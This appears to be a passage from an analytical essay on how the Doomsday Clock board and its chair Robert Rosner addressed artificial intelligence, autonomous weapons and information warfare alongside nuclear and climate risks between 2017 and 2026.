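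The press release that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) issued with the statement listed "disruptive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the major factors in the decision. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) accordingly reported the use of artificial intelligence without adequate controls as one of the reasons for the move. It was not one of the reasons for the 2018 setting.

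People at the Bulletin have continued to write about the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* on a Vatican meeting where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that the "AI-nuke nexus" was eroding human control over existential decisions. The board has not changed the Clock since January, and according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026), the next announcement is expected in January 2027.

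### Whether the Clock underrates artificial intelligence

Critics could object that the board still takes artificial intelligence too lightly in the 2026 text. The text discusses it after nuclear weapons, climate change and biology. It covers errors, propaganda, pathogens and military use, but neither the statement nor the longer section considers systems that escape human control, a possibility that worries many people who think artificial intelligence could cause extinction.

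In September 2026 an American interviewer asked Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who now chairs the board, about researchers who put the probability of such an extinction at around 10 percent. If that figure were even roughly right, artificial intelligence would belong beside nuclear war at the head of the statement. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), Holz was glad that people could at last begin to discuss these risks globally. He described artificial intelligence as an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the Manhattan Project because both involved a new and extraordinarily powerful technology.

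This is only a partial answer, because Holz neither endorsed nor disputed the 10 percent figure. His comparison with the atomic bomb is stronger than anything in the January statement. The board may not have given the subject more space because his colleagues were less worried than he was, or perhaps his view had hardened in the eight months between the statement and the interview. As with Rosner, the chair's comments in an interview don't necessarily reflect the board's view.

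*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) offers a better defense of the board's approach. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herb Lin was the board's cyber policy specialist in 2017 and 2018. They argue that existing AI systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. On this view, much of the danger from AI is part of the nuclear danger, and the board can take it seriously without ranking it first.

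That reply won't satisfy someone who thinks the main danger comes from the machines themselves. The Clock's setting can't resolve the dispute either, because nobody outside the board knows how much of the four-second move in 2026 was due to artificial intelligence.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

When the board asked for new institutions in January 2018, governments already had a forum for negotiating about autonomous weapons. Their experts had been meeting under a UN weapons convention since 2014, but the board did not mention those meetings.

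UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported on 21 November 2026 that the latest round, in Geneva, had ended with a plan for further talks but no firm commitment to restrain these weapons. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reported humanitarian groups' warning that military artificial intelligence was advancing far faster than diplomacy. The board had written something similar about technology in general.

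The main obstacle in Geneva was therefore disagreement among governments, including some of the largest arms producers, rather than the lack of an institution. A new body like the one the board proposed would probably have faced the same disagreement.

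## What Rosner said in public

### The January 2017 announcement

Rosner was co-chair of the board when it moved the Clock in January 2017, but other people explained the decision. The Bulletin's press release did not name him, and Krauss and Titley wrote the article in The New York Times. NTI's report on the event, *“Doomsday Clock” Moves Closest to Midnight Since the Cold War*, quotes Krauss and Thomas Pickering, a former US ambassador. According to Davey, it was also Krauss who raised technology, warning that innovation was moving at "a speed that challenges society's ability to keep pace". Bronson gave the interviews for WTTW's *Doomsday Clock Moves 30 Seconds Closer to Midnight* (2017) and The A.V. Club's *The people behind the Doomsday Clock explain why we’re so close*.

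Rosner seems to have said nothing in public about the 2017 setting when the Bulletin announced it, though one account leaves a little room for doubt. *It is now 2.5 minutes to midnight*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group opposed to nuclear power, reports that one speaker warned about cyberattacks on the electricity grid, which nuclear plants rely on to run their cooling systems, and that another praised nuclear power as a hopeful technology. Either remark would have suited a former director of Argonne, but the group named neither speaker, and no other account lists Rosner among the speakers.

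### The January 2018 news conference

A year later Rosner was sole chair. A notice by Sinclaire (2018) lists him as one of five speakers for the news conference on 25 January, with Bronson, Krauss, Squassoni and the climate specialist Sivan Kartha.

Rosner criticised the Trump administration for "inconsistency", which he said made nuclear risks worse, according to AFP's *Nuclear concerns push 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight* (2018). He said allies and adversaries had to work through "a thicket of conflicting policy statements" from a government that had lost many of its foreign policy professionals. The administration was about to publish its nuclear policy, which he thought would probably give nuclear weapons more roles and "lower the threshold for nuclear use". He also said all the major nuclear powers were investing in their arsenals.

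AFP did not quote Rosner on technology. Krauss covered only the part of that subject that concerned information. He said that a global "abuse of information", fuelled by reliance on the internet, had led the public to lose trust in politics, the media and science, and that this made it harder to deal with "the real problems the world faces".

Little of what Rosner said was in his own words. His complaint about a thicket of conflicting statements also appears in the board's statement and in the Bulletin's press release, where Squassoni makes it in almost the same words. The blog Desdemona Despair posted a copy of the release below the Washington Post's news story by Bever, Kaplan and Ohlheiser (2018). Squassoni's version describes the president as "undisciplined and disruptive", a phrase missing from AFP's quotation of Rosner, while Rosner said that the administration lacked a coherent foreign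 policy, "much less" a nuclear one. Differences this small could come from a speaker improvising or a reporter trimming, so they reveal very little about Rosner's own opinions.

The release gives Rosner a different quotation, which UChicago News repeated the next day. He hoped people would understand the new setting as "an urgent warning of global danger". He said that world leaders should have dealt with "looming nuclear danger and the continuing march of climate change" long ago, and that citizens should now demand that they do so. This quotation also repeats the board's text, and it mentions no technology apart from nuclear weapons.

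The Bulletin's staff had been similarly selective in the rest of the release. The release includes the board's recommendation on the misuse of information technology but omits the last of its ten recommendations, the only one on autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. A reporter who relied on the release would not have learned that the board had written about either subject.

### The article with Krauss

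Rosner's longest published comment on the Clock from these years is *We're as Close to Doomsday Today*, an article that he and Krauss wrote for The Washington Post on the day of the announcement. It begins with North Korea, whose weapons programme had made remarkable progress while Trump and Kim Jong Un traded threats. Krauss and Rosner expected the effects to reach beyond the region as other countries reconsidered whether treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons still served them. Relations between the United States and Russia had made matters worse, since both countries were upgrading their arsenals and avoiding arms control talks. The article also mentions tension in the South China Sea, the growing arsenals of India and Pakistan, and doubts about American support for the nuclear deal with Iran.

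On climate change, they said that carbon dioxide emissions had not begun the sustained decline needed, and that countries would have to cut them significantly even to keep to the level of risk accepted in Paris. The Trump administration had decided "essentially to turn a blind eye" in a year of powerful hurricanes, extreme heat and a record low winter maximum for Arctic sea ice. Krauss and Rosner thought this situation would justify moving the Clock even without their last point, which was that the United States had given up its leading role in solving international problems and that nobody could reliably predict what it would do.

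In an article of more than 700 words, they gave the newer technologies one 19-word sentence. It comes at the end of the nuclear passage and describes cyberthreats to power grids, water supplies and military systems as "a related danger". They did not mention artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons or biotechnology.

Editing does not seem to explain this. The version above is a reprint in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The copy on Desdemona Despair is slightly fuller, with Trump's "threats" as well as his comments and the phrase about an undisciplined and disruptive president, but it has the same single sentence on technology. The University of Chicago's energy institute posted the opening paragraphs with a link to the Post, and these have the reprint's milder wording, so the Post itself may have toned the article down. An earlier, unpublished draft could have said more about technology.

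The article is also less personal than its byline suggests. Several of its sentences, including those on North Korea's progress, the urgency of climate change and America's retreat from leadership, are almost identical to passages of the board's statement quoted in the press release. Krauss and Rosner, or someone at the Bulletin working for them, shortened the statement and lightly reworded it. The article is therefore reasonable evidence of what Rosner was content to leave out, though poor evidence of how he would have described these dangers himself.

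The most important omission is information warfare, which the board had counted as part of the situation that would in itself justify moving the hand. In Krauss and Rosner's version, nuclear danger and climate change were enough to justify the move, and cyberattacks were an aggravating factor. This is the closest anyone on the board came to saying in print that the Clock would have moved in 2018 without the new technologies. They may not have intended to say it, since they had to cut a long document to fit a newspaper page.

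### Later remarks as chair

When the board left the Clock at two minutes to midnight in January 2019, Rosner told reporters that this was "bad news indeed". He described "the disturbing reality in which things are not getting better", according to AFP's *'Doomsday Clock' stays at two mins to midnight* (2019). In AFP's account, Bronson called that reality "the new abnormal". Her foreword to that year's statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) discussed technology at greater length than anything Rosner is quoted as saying. She wrote that science was "racing forward" and that the world desperately needed new ways to govern potentially dangerous technologies.

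In January 2020, when the board moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight, Rosner defined the "new abnormal" in WTTW's *Doomsday Clock Moves 20 Seconds Closer to Midnight* as "a dismal state of affairs in the realms of nuclear security and climate change" and said that it now seemed to be lasting. He also said information warfare was "subverting our ability to arrive at a consensus on the solutions needed". He was more hopeful in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock closer than ever before to apocalypse*, recalling that people had come together even in the worst periods of the Cold War.

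Rosner's comment on information warfare is his clearest known statement about the newer dangers. Like Krauss and the board in 2018, he was concerned that information warfare made the other dangers harder to deal with. He did not present it as a third catastrophe that might happen by itself. The board's January 2020 statement also warned about the frenzied pace of artificial intelligence, but neither WTTW nor UChicago News quoted Rosner on that subject.

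### Rosner on artificial intelligence

Rosner appears to have published nothing about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and none of the interviews and press reports described here quotes him on the subject. Reporters used only a few sentences from each of the Bulletin's filmed announcements, so he may have mentioned it on stage without being quoted.

In January 2020 Bronson, Holz and Kartha of the Bulletin answered questions from the public on Reddit. Rosner did not take part. One person asked which future dangers might match nuclear war and climate change. The reply, signed with Bronson's initials, listed gene editing, engineered pandemics, "the future use of artificial intelligence" and cyber threats.

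He discussed the Clock again in February 2023, with Abby Hornacek on a Fox News podcast. According to Fox News Radio's description of the episode, *What Is The Doomsday Clock?*, he covered the Clock's origins, how the Bulletin reconsiders the time each year, and why people should take it as a warning rather than a countdown. The description doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but it is only a few lines long, so they may still have discussed it.

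Rosner was president of the American Physical Society in 2023, when ChatGPT was making artificial intelligence a common topic of conversation. When the society's newspaper, APS News, asked about his plans, he talked about free access to scientific journals, closer ties with other scientific societies and the public's growing distrust of experts, which he found especially worrying where it followed party lines. He also discussed nuclear power and the origin of cosmic magnetic fields. The society's *Annual Report 2023* does warn about "unscrupulous, AI-generated papers", but in the letter by its chief executive, Jonathan Bagger. Rosner's own letter is about members, meetings and journals.

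The society later launched *PRX Intelligence*, a journal about artificial intelligence and physics, while Rosner was the society's editor in chief. APS News (2025) interviewed Anatole von Lilienfeld, the journal's chief editor, about it. Rosner's recent public work has been on energy. In December 2025 he wrote an article on new reactor designs for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to the Bulletin's summary (2025), he asked whether they are safer than older ones, whether they change how countries must handle nuclear waste, and whether they make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs invited him and Bronson to discuss the revival of nuclear power in March 2026.

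One of Rosner's recurring themes does resemble the board's argument that institutions were failing to keep up with what scientists and engineers could build. In a 2023 profile, EPIC's *Continuing a legacy of leadership*, he said that the scientific route to a cleaner energy system was fairly clear but that the policy route was much harder. He said the American electricity grid could not distribute enough power to electrify transport, manufacturing and heating, and that fifty state regulators stood in the way of fixing it, which he called "a political problem" and not "a physics problem".

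Rosner was explaining why governments are slow to adopt useful technology, not why they fail to restrain a dangerous one, so his remark doesn't show that he thinks the same about artificial intelligence. It also doesn't indicate how dangerous he considers artificial intelligence or how soon he expects trouble from it. Interviewers mostly asked him about physics, energy and the Clock in general, so his silence on artificial intelligence isn't evidence of doubt.

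### Personal priorities or an agreed message

Rosner may have emphasized nuclear weapons and climate change because he considered them the greater dangers. He had spent years on nuclear energy policy, and he told APS News that he cared about energy because of climate change. He and Krauss wrote a full newspaper article that left out even information warfare, which the board had listed among its reasons.

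But the speakers in January 2018 also seem to have divided the subjects among themselves. Kartha spoke about the climate, Squassoni about Russia, Krauss about information and Rosner about American nuclear policy. Rosner and Squassoni could swap a paragraph of the board's statement, which suggests that they were working from shared material. Bronson wrote in the 2018 foreword that the statement was meant to "speak with one voice", and a chair has more reason than anyone to keep to it.

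The agreed message explains the news conference better than a personal ranking does, because it accounts for the repeated wording. It also fits what happened in 2020, when Rosner spoke about information warfare while Squassoni and Kartha again covered nuclear weapons and the climate. He could have left the subject to someone else if he had thought it unimportant.

The article is harder to explain this way, because Rosner and Krauss were not sharing the subjects with three other speakers. Krauss had the topic of information at the news conference that same day, but the article he signed with Rosner leaves it out. The two men were at least willing to base their public case for the 2018 setting almost entirely on nuclear weapons and climate change. But the board had also ranked those dangers first, so Rosner could have been following both the agreed message and his own convictions.
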